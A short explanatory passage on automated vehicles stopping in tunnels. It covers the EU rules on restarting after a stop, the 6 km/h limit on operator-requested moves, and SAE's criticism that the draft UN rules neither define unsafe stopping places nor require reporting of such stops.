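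A vehicle that stops in a tunnel may also have trouble leaving it. Under the 2022 EU regulation, it may drive off only after its self-checks or an operator have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. If the cause was lost satellite reception, it will persist while the vehicle is in the tunnel. An operator on board or at a remote centre can request a move to a better place nearby, at no more than 6 km/h. At that speed, the vehicle takes ten minutes to cover a kilometre of tunnel, with faster traffic approaching from behind.

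Operators may also find it hard to learn how dangerous such stops are. In April 2026 the engineering body SAE pointed out that the draft UN rules did not define an unsafe stopping place, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The draft also did not require manufacturers to report stops completed in such places, or conflicts with other traffic as the vehicle stopped. Unless operators collect this data themselves, they will have to guess the crash risk of a tunnel stop.
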